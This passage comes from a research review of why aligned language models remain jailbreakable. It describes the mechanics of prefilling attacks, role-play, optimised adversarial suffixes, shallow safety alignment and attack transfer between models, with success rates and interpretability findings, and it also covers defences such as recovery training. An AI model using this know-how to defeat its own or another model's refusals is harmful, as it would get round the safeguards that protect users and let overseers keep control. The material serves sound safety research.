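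Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the activations at the start of the reply to restore the lost contrast. With the best settings, the models refused every request in the group they had previously answered, but the researchers had computed the edit from those same requests. They later tested requests they had set aside, this time reversing the average effect of adding a fictional scenario. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 59 percentage points in Llama and 75 in Gemma, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 34 and 87 points. The edited activations clearly influence refusal, but the edit did not simply restore Gemma's recognition of harm, since it increased refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones.

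Kumar and Ahuja found a similar change of position by analyzing one jailbreak at a time. Their method compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. It estimates which feature, at which token, would do most to restore the original prediction if given its value from the plain request. It makes that change, recalculates, and repeats until the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this took six changes on average, while older methods generally still failed after 20. The most important changes were at the tokens of the user's request in earlier layers and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later layers.

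These results suggest that the model's signal of harm starts at the words of the request, and that later layers move some of it to the end of the prompt, where it affects the reply. Role-play interferes mainly with that transfer or with later steps. Rewriting or encoding the request can interfere earlier. Attacks that write the start of the model's answer can't change either signal at the prompt tokens, because a model of this kind computes each token's activations without access to later tokens.

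### Refusal-escape directions

All of these studies compare finished jailbreaks with plain requests. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* instead examines what about a harmful request allows an attack to work, and concludes that the directions an attack follows exist before the attacker writes anything.

The argument treats the prompt as a point in a continuous space, made up of the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. Let g be the gradient of the model's preference for answering over refusing, which is the direction of change in the input that raises this preference fastest. Let u be a unit vector along which a change in the input would alter how harmful the request seems to the model. The refusal-escape direction is the part of g that remains after removing u:

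R = g − (u · g) u

Computing R is the same operation as ablating a direction, applied to a gradient. A small step along R makes an answer more likely and, to a first approximation, leaves the perceived harm unchanged. If refusal depended on perceived harm alone, g would be parallel to u and R would be zero. A nonzero R therefore means that something besides perceived harm can affect whether the model refuses.

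The paper proves that R is a sum of contributions from the parts of the network. Some come from attention and the MLPs, which training can shape very flexibly. Others come from normalisation (a rescaling step inside each layer), from the connections that carry the residual stream past each layer, and from a mismatch at the end of the network between the harm signal and the choice to answer or refuse. To remove R completely, attention and the MLPs would have to cancel the other contributions for every harmful input in a region. The functions involved are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values in all connected regions. Cancelling R for harmful inputs would therefore fix how the same components behave on harmless ones. If good answers to harmless requests need different behaviour, no setting of the parameters can both cancel R and give those answers. The proof covers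 only complete removal, and leaves open whether training could make R too small for an attacker to use.

The researchers tested five attack methods on five aligned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, using 100 successful jailbreaks for each pair of model and attack. They gradually turned each plain request into its jailbreak by blending the input vectors of the two prompts, filling any gaps in the shorter prompt with blank placeholders. In many cases, the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the way from the request to the jailbreak.

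The experiments support the theory less strongly than they appear to. The researchers had no independent measure of u, so they assumed that a model's reaction to a plain harmful request depends only on harm, and set u equal to the direction of g at that request. This makes R zero at the unmodified request by construction, and R becomes nonzero only when they add placeholders. For example, if the plain request has one coordinate and g = 4, then u = 1 and R = 0. After they add one placeholder, g might be (4, 3), while u becomes (1, 0) because it covers only the original request. Then R = (0, 3), which is the model's sensitivity to whatever an attacker puts in the new position.

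The other main result has a similar problem. R accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering along the path from request to jailbreak. But if the attack only adds text to the request, the tokens that u covers don't change along the path, so R accounts for the whole shift by definition. The result is more informative for attacks that reword the request.

A precise statement of the blocked-refusal hypothesis remains, as does evidence that the mismatch at the end of the network was the most consistent contributor to R. According to this hypothesis, the final choice between answering and refusing depends partly on something other than harm.

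The theory does little to explain where that dependence comes from. The proof doesn't refer to how the model was trained, and a base model has the same normalisation and residual connections as its aligned version. So part of the weakness could come from the network's design rather than from either stage of training. The mismatch at the end of the network could come from pretraining, when the model learned to continue text according to many cues besides harm, or from safety tuning that linked refusal too weakly to harm. Measurements on aligned models alone can't distinguish these explanations.

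### Whether the harm signal comes from pretraining

The same limitation applies to the studies of harm and refusal signals. Zhao and colleagues used instruct models because those are the ones people use. The models in the other experiments had also gone through post-training, so evidence that harm recognition survives a jailbreak doesn't show that pretraining produced it.

The refusal signal is more clearly connected to post-training. It appears at template tokens, on which most base models have had little training. Refusal doesn't always need these tokens, since some base models refuse in an ordinary dialogue format. But an attack that blocks refusal at the template tokens probably acts on something that tuning at least reshaped.

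The best evidence that the harm signal comes from pretraining is in base models, where the directions that Arditi and colleagues studied and the neurons that Kazemi and colleagues studied already largely separated harmful from harmless requests. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed their internal harm signal. This suggests that harm recognition is more firmly established than refusal. However, training a model to answer harmful requests doesn't specifically train it to stop recognising harm, so the signal might have survived even if safety tuning had created it.

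A signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts may also have little to do with harm. In an exploratory analysis of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, found a simple direction that scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 90% of the time, even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Much of this early separation evidently came from particular words, because rewording the test prompts to remove shared vocabulary lowered the figure to roughly 60–80% at early checkpoints. It then gradually improved over training.

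They also steered the finished instruct model with harmfulness directions from different checkpoints. Directions from late in pretraining had the expected effect, though it was modest. The effect was much larger with directions from any post-training checkpoint. However, Maruyama and Pace counted refusals rather than judgements of harm, so tuning may have strengthened the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal without changing the signal much.

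## Attacks that begin the model's answer

Some attacks leave the prompt and its harm signal unchanged and act only on the answer. The simplest is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few tokens of the model's answer as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it.

Prefilling is the clearest case of a jailbreak that exploits what a model learned in pretraining. A model trained to predict the next token learns to continue a text the way it began, and a text that begins as a helpful answer usually continues as one.

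### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that the same tendency can make a base model look safe. They gave two base models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a public test set, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They then repeated the test, but began each answer for the model with one of five stock refusals.

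| Base model | Harmful answers, no opening supplied | Harmful answers after a refusal opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the wording |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1%, depending on the wording |

The aligned versions of these models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions without being given the start of a refusal. Starting the base models' answers with a few words of refusal closed most of the gap between them and the aligned versions, because pretraining text seldom refuses a request and then fulfills it.

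Because of this, safety tuning only has to make the model open with a refusal, which the model can then complete using what it learned in pretraining. Qi and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the instructions.

To see whether tuning had taken the shortcut, they fed harmful answers to each aligned model and its base model and compared the two models' predictions at every position. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, an aligned model predicts much the same next tokens as its base model.

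Safety tuning is fragile if it lowers only the probability of a harmful answer's first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of that token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8 in a base model, so their product is 0.4. If tuning lowers the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0008, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the model still completes the harmful answer with probability 0.8.

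When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

### Why tuning stops at the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has no chance to penalise what would have come next.

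Two later papers argue that the gradients (the signals that determine how training changes the parameters) would concentrate on early tokens anyway. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues say in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) that early tokens have shorter chains of dependencies behind them, so less of the training signal gets lost. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

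The first reason is doubtful because, during training, a transformer processes all positions in parallel through the same number of layers, so later tokens don't get deeper computation. The second is more plausible, but the formula that Bach and colleagues propose for gradient size counts only the loss at a single position, so it would miss the effect. In their plots for Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models falls from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 near the twentieth. This confirms the pattern but doesn't explain it, because the plots show the outcome of training rather than the gradients.

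*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation, which starts from pretraining. Given the start of a refusal, a base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on those later tokens changes it little. The gradient that Labunets used for OLMo, g = Wp − w, shows the same effect. If the model already gives the correct token a probability near 1, Wp is almost equal to w and the gradient nearly vanishes. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both SFT and DPO and extend it over many training steps. Under their assumptions, tuning changes the model's predictions of early tokens and leaves its later predictions close to the base model's.

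The proof needs the base model to be almost certain of each later token, and it isn't. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both kinds of text the probability rose sharply after the first few positions, but it levelled off at around 0.5. For a correct token with probability p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p:

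| Probability of the correct token | Push on its score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 (an unlikely first word of a refusal) | 0.95 |
| 0.5 (roughly the measured level at later positions) | 0.5 |
| 0.99 (what the proof has in mind) | 0.01 |

At the measured level, later tokens still receive about half the push of a very surprising first token. The theorem is also uninformative at that level. It assumes a probability above 1 − ε and bounds the squared size of a certain matrix of derivatives below 2ε. With ε = 0.5, that limit is 1, which holds for any probability distribution. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption.

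Some direct evidence that gradients concentrate early in the answer comes from fine-tuning that removes safety training instead of adding it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers and recorded the gradient at each token position. It was much larger at the first few tokens, where the aligned model gave the harmful answers the lowest probability. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%.

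Pretraining is therefore a plausible contributor to the shallowness of tuning, alongside the lack of examples that refuse partway through an answer.

### What a prefilled answer does inside the model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens inside instruction-tuned models when someone else has written a short, agreeable opening to the model's answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

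| Model | Plain request | Prefilled answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Kwon counted refusals by matching stock phrases, but in a sample from the smallest model, a closer reading found that 45 of the 48 non-refusals contained coherent harmful material.

Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise harmful requests at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the requests that the model answered under attack had an average harm score of 0.975, against 0.055 for harmless requests. The attack could not have lowered this score, because it doesn't change the prompt, but the result shows that the model answered even though its activations carried a strong signal of harm. This is a clear case of a blocked refusal, one of the possibilities described in the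 previous section.

A strong opening seems to outweigh the harm signal without erasing it. With a weaker, less committed opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores. Depending on the layer, a refused request scored higher than an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the activations over the answer. The model refused 48% of the requests when the direction was added at one layer and 33% at another, compared with 14% and 16% for random directions of the same length. Adding the direction over only the first half of the answer (the opening and about seven generated tokens) led to 42% refusal, about the same as the 41% from adding it over the whole answer. Adding it over only the second half led to 6%, even at double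 strength.

The random directions were necessary because an edit can disrupt the answer so badly that the model starts again with a refusal, whatever the edit represents. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful prompts brought refusal back to 100%, but so did replacing it with the average for harmless prompts.

The harm direction seems to capture only part of what the model needs to refuse. Kwon averaged the difference between the model's early activations when it refused a plain request and when it complied under attack. Adding this average difference made the model refuse 74% of requests not used in the calculation, while adding a random vector of the same length restored no refusals.

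Kwon next tested how the opening continues to influence the answer as the model generates it. When Kwon blocked the early generated tokens from attending to the opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24% and harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. The fall in harmful content was larger than the rise in refusals, which means that many answers lost their harmful content without becoming refusals. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%, and blocking the later tokens' attention to the opening had almost no effect.

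### The same dependence in base models

Repeating this on base models gave the most important result about where the weakness comes from. The table shows how often they produced harmful content after the same kind of opening.

| Base model | Attention intact | Early attention to the opening blocked | Equal attention blocked elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

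The mechanism that sustains a prefilled answer is therefore present before safety tuning, affects what the base model writes, and responds to the same intervention in much the same way as it does in the tuned model. Few other jailbreak experiments come this close to the strong test for a weakness from pretraining. Kwon concludes that the prefilled opening works mostly through ordinary continuation and doesn't need a special mechanism that suppresses safety.

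Some of the drop in harmful content could be a drop in coherent content of any kind, because text depends heavily on the words just before it. Kwon reports that the base model's output degraded when it lost access to those words. The control does not rule this out, because it removed attention to more distant text, which may matter less. Even so, the attack would still rely on a general dependence on recent words, which comes from pretraining.

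Safety tuning changes what the model does once the opening stops influencing it. When Kwon blocked attention to the opening, the instruct model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon treats the base model as having no refusal to return to, which is a little too strong, since base Qwen models refuse some harmful requests. The instruct model's much larger shift towards refusal is still consistent with tuning having built or reinforced a safeguard.

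The model follows the subject of an opening as well as its tone. When Kwon supplied an equally agreeable opening about a harmless topic, none of the answers to harmful requests contained harmful procedures, compared with 47% under the attack. The opening has to make the harmful answer the natural thing to write next, and agreement alone doesn't do that.

### Attention heads for continuing and for refusing

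If continuation and refusal compete, researchers might be able to find the components that drive each. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for them among attention heads by putting the same agreeable words either inside the user's message or at the start of the model's answer and comparing the results. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the harmful requests when the words were in the user's message, but complied with 16% to 58% of them, depending on the test set, when the words began its own answer. Because the wording was identical, the effect came from whether the words appeared to be the user's or the model's.

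They then found heads that contributed to the difference and switched each one off. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. The table shows the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat when they removed three heads of one type or multiplied their output by five.

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
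| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 58% |
| Remove safety heads | 34% | 75% |
| Remove continuation heads | 11% | 44% |
| Remove random heads | 16% | 58% |
| Amplify safety heads | 4% | 16% |
| Amplify continuation heads | 64% | 92% |

The way Deng and colleagues labelled the heads determines the directions of the removal results, so the directions don't independently support the labels. The sizes of the effects are more informative. Removing random heads had almost no effect, so the chosen ones do matter. But removing the continuation heads left most of the attack's success in place, which suggests that the tendency to continue is spread over many more components. Amplifying the heads to five times their normal strength had large effects, but they may do less in an ordinary attack.

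The safety heads also had different functions in the two models tested. In Llama, they appear to help recognise harm, since removing them cut the share of harmful requests that the model labelled as harmful from 89% to 52%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing them left this share at 97%, but amplifying them made the model say "No" more often regardless of the correct answer, so they appear to produce refusals.

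Deng and colleagues attribute the continuation drive to pretraining and the safety heads to alignment. This is probably right, but they tested only chat models. Switching off the same heads in the base models while they continue ordinary text would show whether these heads had that role before alignment.

### How much text it takes to outweigh tuning

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a more general argument, which covers prompts as well as prefilled answers. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text, P₊, and a badly behaved one, P₋:

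P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. One natural reason for the mixture is that pretraining text comes from many sources, some of them hateful or dangerous. Suppose safety tuning makes α very small but not zero. After the model has read a text s, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the next sentence comes from the bad component:

odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

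Any text that the bad component would be more likely to produce raises these odds. Each token's evidence adds to the logarithm of the odds. If α is 0.001, the log odds start at −6.9. If each token adds 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the odds are even after 6.9/0.5, or about 14 tokens.

| Tokens read | Log odds | Weight of the bad component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| 5 | −4.4 | 0.01 |
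| 10 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 0.96 |

Stronger tuning of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Cutting the starting weight by another factor of a thousand, to one in a million, costs the attacker only 14 more tokens. The theorem in Wolf and colleagues has the same logarithmic form. It guarantees that a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the model's average behaviour within ε of a chosen bad level, where β is the evidence that each sentence adds.

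For Llama models, they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and log 1/α at 18 to 30. The example's 0.5 nats per token comes to 10 nats for a 20-token sentence, which is within their range for β, but its starting weight of 0.001 is far too high. With their estimates of α, the example would need 36 to 60 tokens. In a test on Llama 2 13B Chat, their fitted values implied that about three sentences would be needed, close to the number needed in practice.

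This suggests an attractive explanation of prefilling, though it goes beyond what they tested. An aligned model almost never starts to comply with a dangerous request, so a few words of compliance in its own answer are strong evidence for the bad component. The same words in a user's message are much weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves, which would explain the contrast that Deng and colleagues found. A longer and more committed opening should also be harder to undo. Kwon found that adding the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a very short opening, but in at most 12% after a long, committed one.

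The assumptions are demanding, however. Wolf and colleagues could not extract real components from a model, so in place of the bad component they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly. Their main experiments concerned how agreeable the model's statements were and its views on immigration, and the results may not carry over to refusing dangerous requests.

Evidence for the bad component also has to keep accumulating as the prompt grows. If the text in the example supplied at most 3 nats in total, the bad component's weight would level off at about 2%, however long the prompt. The bad component must also stay bad after every possible text, which rules out a model that begins a harmful answer and then abandons it.

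Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than after reinforcement learning. They conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so that each harmful sentence carries more evidence. In the example, reducing the evidence from 0.5 to 0.1 nats per token would raise the length needed from 14 tokens to 69. The pretrained model is still easier to misalign, because bad behaviour is much more likely in it to begin with.

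### Whether the fault lies in tuning

Someone who blames safety tuning can reasonably reply that continuing text is normal for any language model, and that the flaw is in how developers trained the model to refuse. They trained it to refuse at the start of an answer but never to stop partway through. If so, the right training should fix the problem without changing what the model learned in pretraining.

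Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which the answer sometimes began harmfully before switching to a refusal. When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% for the retrained model. The retrained model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

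Training a model to recover from harmful text in its answer also gives partial protection when that text appears at positions the training didn't cover. Lyu and colleagues gave copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat one of three kinds of further training. They tested models with harmful text placed either at the start of the answer or after the answer had begun as a refusal. Each cell shows the rate of harmful output after 25 and after 100 tokens of harmful text.

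| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text after a refusal has begun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 75% / 84% | 77% / 86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4% / 21% | 18% / 34% |
| Recovery from harmful text at varied positions | 7% / 21% | 3% / 6% |

More of the usual refusal training left the model highly vulnerable to these attacks. A model that had already begun to refuse was no safer, so keeping the first few tokens safe isn't enough. Both kinds of recovery training helped greatly, and training with text inserted at varied positions worked best against attacks that did the same. The same pretrained tendency can lead to very different failure rates, depending on the tuning.

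Other methods also affect later positions in the answer. Bach and colleagues penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and the success rate of prefilling fell from 96% to 16% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 86% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used DPO with a staged curriculum. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly tuning suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the curriculum, and the models resisted prefilling better. Since the measure was 3.3 with standard DPO, even ordinary tuning seems to have some effect that deep in an answer.

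Recovery training teaches the model that a harmful beginning can lead to a refusal. In terms of the mixture, this makes the beginning weaker evidence of a harmful ending, an effect that Wolf and colleagues assumed away. Tuning that only lowers α can't have this effect.

The remaining failures are a reason not to attribute everything to tuning. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the model trained to recover from a harmful start failed five times as often after 100 harmful tokens as after 25. Its training examples contained 50, so the longer text was partly unfamiliar, but the model's tendency to continue may also grow with the amount of text. Qi and colleagues point out that their recovery examples aren't coherent natural language, because the text changes direction partway through the answer. Training has to teach the model to break the pattern of continuing coherently, which it learned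 in pretraining and which is still necessary for every ordinary answer.

Ordinary tuning may also tie the use of the harm signal to particular tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models that were already well into a harmful answer. The harm was hard to read at the tokens the model had just written. But when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, the harm was clearly readable at those tokens, and more so the longer the harmful answer had grown. The model could still assess the harm, but mainly at tokens that normally appear only before the answer begins.

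## Optimised suffixes and their transfer between checkpoints

An attacker who controls only the user's message can't write the start of the model's answer, but can add an optimised suffix to the request. This is a short, usually meaningless string that a search algorithm has chosen to make the model comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They optimised suffixes on two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The suffixes had close to 100% success on several open models not used in the search, and also worked to some extent on closed models.

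The transfer of optimised suffixes between checkpoints could help show which stage of training they exploit. If a suffix works on a model it was not optimised for, the two models probably share a weakness. If they also share their pretraining but not their safety tuning, the weakness probably comes from pretraining. Most transfer experiments so far compare one aligned model with another, so they don't isolate pretraining.

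### What a suffix does at the end of the prompt

Arditi and colleagues had found that one optimised string drew attention away from the harmful request in one small model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the effect on a larger scale. They produced 1,200 suffixes on the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, each for a single harmful request, and then tried each one on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this share the suffix's universality.

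To find which attention path suffixes act through, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from different later tokens to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens at the end of the prompt could not attend to the suffix. Blocking attention from other tokens made attacks fail only occasionally. The researchers also copied attention's contribution at those template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

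The suffix affects the answer beyond its opening, so it doesn't work only as prefilling does, by making the model start with an agreeable word and continue from there. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeable opening themselves, blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

They then measured how much of the attention output at the last token of the prompt comes from the suffix. Let y be the vector that attention adds there in one layer, and s the part of y that comes from the suffix's tokens. The suffix's dominance is

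D = (s · y) / (y · y)

and the dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (2, 4) and the request contributes (1, 0), then y = (3, 4). The suffix's dominance is 22/25, or 0.88, and the request's is 0.12.

On average across the upper half of the layers, optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they supplied almost all of the attention output, while the harmful request's contribution faded from the early layers onward. Chowdhury and colleagues saw something similar under role-play, where the harm signal stayed strong at the request but was weak where the reply began.

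Across 350 suffixes, the more universal ones also tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, which leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The relationship held when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful answers.

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention on the attention contributions from the user's text to the final template tokens. The strongest 1% were shrunk to a tenth of their size. The test used attack prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded on each model.

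| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% |

Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Suffixes evidently depend on a few unusually strong attention links.

Dominance measures how much the suffix contributes, but not what that contribution does to refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined this with 10,000 suffixes for each of four aligned models. If a is the activation for a plain request, a′ the activation after adding the suffix, and r the refusal direction, then the suffix's push is

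push = a · r − a′ · r

Suffixes that pushed harder against the refusal direction transferred better to other requests, and requests that started less far along that direction were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

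Every model in the two studies was aligned, so neither study shows which stage of training the weakness comes from.

### Suffixes that carry ordinary features

*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea that a suffix that looks meaningless to people might still mean something to the model. The idea came from research on image recognition. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail, work by changing features that help the classifier label ordinary images, even if people don't notice those features. As Ball, Hasrati and colleagues summarise the finding, different models tend to learn similar features of this kind, which makes them vulnerable to the same attacks.

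If the same is true of language models, suffixes would exploit useful things a model has learned from its data. Removing the weakness could then also remove some of the model's ability.

Zhao, Li and colleagues had a model answer 1,000 harmless requests either as poems or point by point, and for each format they learned a single suffix that produced it. They used no harmful requests or answers to learn these suffixes. They then added the suffixes to new harmless requests and to 520 harmful ones.

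| Model | Format | Harmless requests answered in that format | Success on harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Poem | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Point by point | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 74% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | Point by point | 89% | 88% |

A suffix learned entirely from harmless text can therefore defeat refusal. The poem suffix controlled Llama 2's format just as reliably but never produced a harmful answer, so the explanation isn't simply that any strong instruction about format distracts the model. Llama 2 showed nearly the same contrast with suffixes made of input vectors that don't have to correspond to real tokens, with 4% success for poems and 99% for the point-by-point format.

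It's less clear that the format itself defeats refusal. Every answer in the training data also complied with its request, so training may have made the suffixes promote compliance as well as the format. Compliance can't be the whole explanation, because the poem answers complied too, but point-by-point answers may share more of the openings and phrasing an assistant normally uses when it starts to help. A useful control would be to train a suffix on the same harmless answers with their formats mixed at random.

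Zhao, Li and colleagues also learned suffixes from harmful requests and answers, then added them to harmless requests. Some of these suffixes produced a recognisable style, such as answers about basic programming or repetitive answers. The researchers could not identify a style for others, and acknowledge that these suffixes may carry no feature, or one that people fail to recognise.

These results support part of the comparison with images, since at least some suffixes act through features that also have harmless uses. They don't show that the features come from pretraining. Lists and headings are common on the web, but they are also typical of assistant responses, so instruction tuning may have strengthened the feature that the most successful suffix used.

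### Similar models and shared weaknesses

If models share features, attacks should transfer best between models that represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from every model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. The jailbreaks were mostly fixed attacks from a public collection, and optimised suffixes came in a later experiment.

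Angell and colleagues defined a prompt's strength on a model as the average harmfulness score of the model's ten answers to it. They then measured how well a prompt's strength on a source model predicted whether it would succeed on a target model. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

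They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, and then calculated the average overlap between the two models' lists. If each pair of lists shares 60 prompts, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43, because each pair contains 140 different prompts. Rotating one model's internal space doesn't change the result, so two models can be similar by this measure even if their directions don't line up.

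A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues report 380 pairs of models, but they counted each pair once in each direction and averaged the two, so there are only 190 distinct values. Only six models had at least 14 billion parameters, giving 15 distinct pairs, and three of those six were versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

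Models from one family also tend to share pretraining data, post-training methods and chat templates. They could have the same weaknesses for any of these reasons, and their representations would be similar whichever it was. Measuring similarity on harmless prompts excludes refusals but not the effects of post-training, which also changes how a model represents harmless requests. Angell and colleagues also took the representations at the end of the prompt, where the template tokens are.

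A more basic limitation is that the strength score doesn't correct for how a model responds to the plain request. If some of the 313 requests are mild enough that most models answer them without an attack, the models will have similar scores on those requests whether or not they share a weakness to attacks.

### Making two models more alike

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues trained one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), a process called distillation. The training data combined the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions with the student's own refusals, which were included to preserve its ability to refuse. It contained none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. They did this for three student-teacher pairs, each combining models from two different families.

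In the largest pair, with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, distillation raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the average overlap between their lists of 100 neighbouring prompts grew from about 44 prompts to 59. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student became more likely to succeed on the teacher. Suffixes optimised on the distilled student also worked better on the teacher than those optimised on the original student.

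The student never saw how the teacher handles harmful requests, so the improvement can't have come from copying its refusals directly. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not only a failure of safety training to generalise. The original transfer results may partly reflect the same effect, since Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

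However, distillation may have made the students harder or easier to jailbreak as well as more similar to the teacher. That would change which attacks counted as strong and how much optimisation a suffix needed. Training a student to imitate a third model, then attacking the original teacher with suffixes found on that student, would show whether similarity to the teacher itself matters. A flaw in representations also doesn't necessarily come from pretraining, because the teacher's harmless answers reflect both its pretraining and its post-training.

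*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of the study published in 2026, reports that persona attacks transfer far more often than cipher attacks. This is plausible because almost any chat model can follow a description of a character, while models differ in how well they read ciphers.

The term "shared representations" also needs to be interpreted carefully, because an attack on one network's internal activations can fail on another network that computes the same function. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this. It also compares attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change its activations directly. The activation attacks jailbroke the language models they targeted but did not transfer to others.

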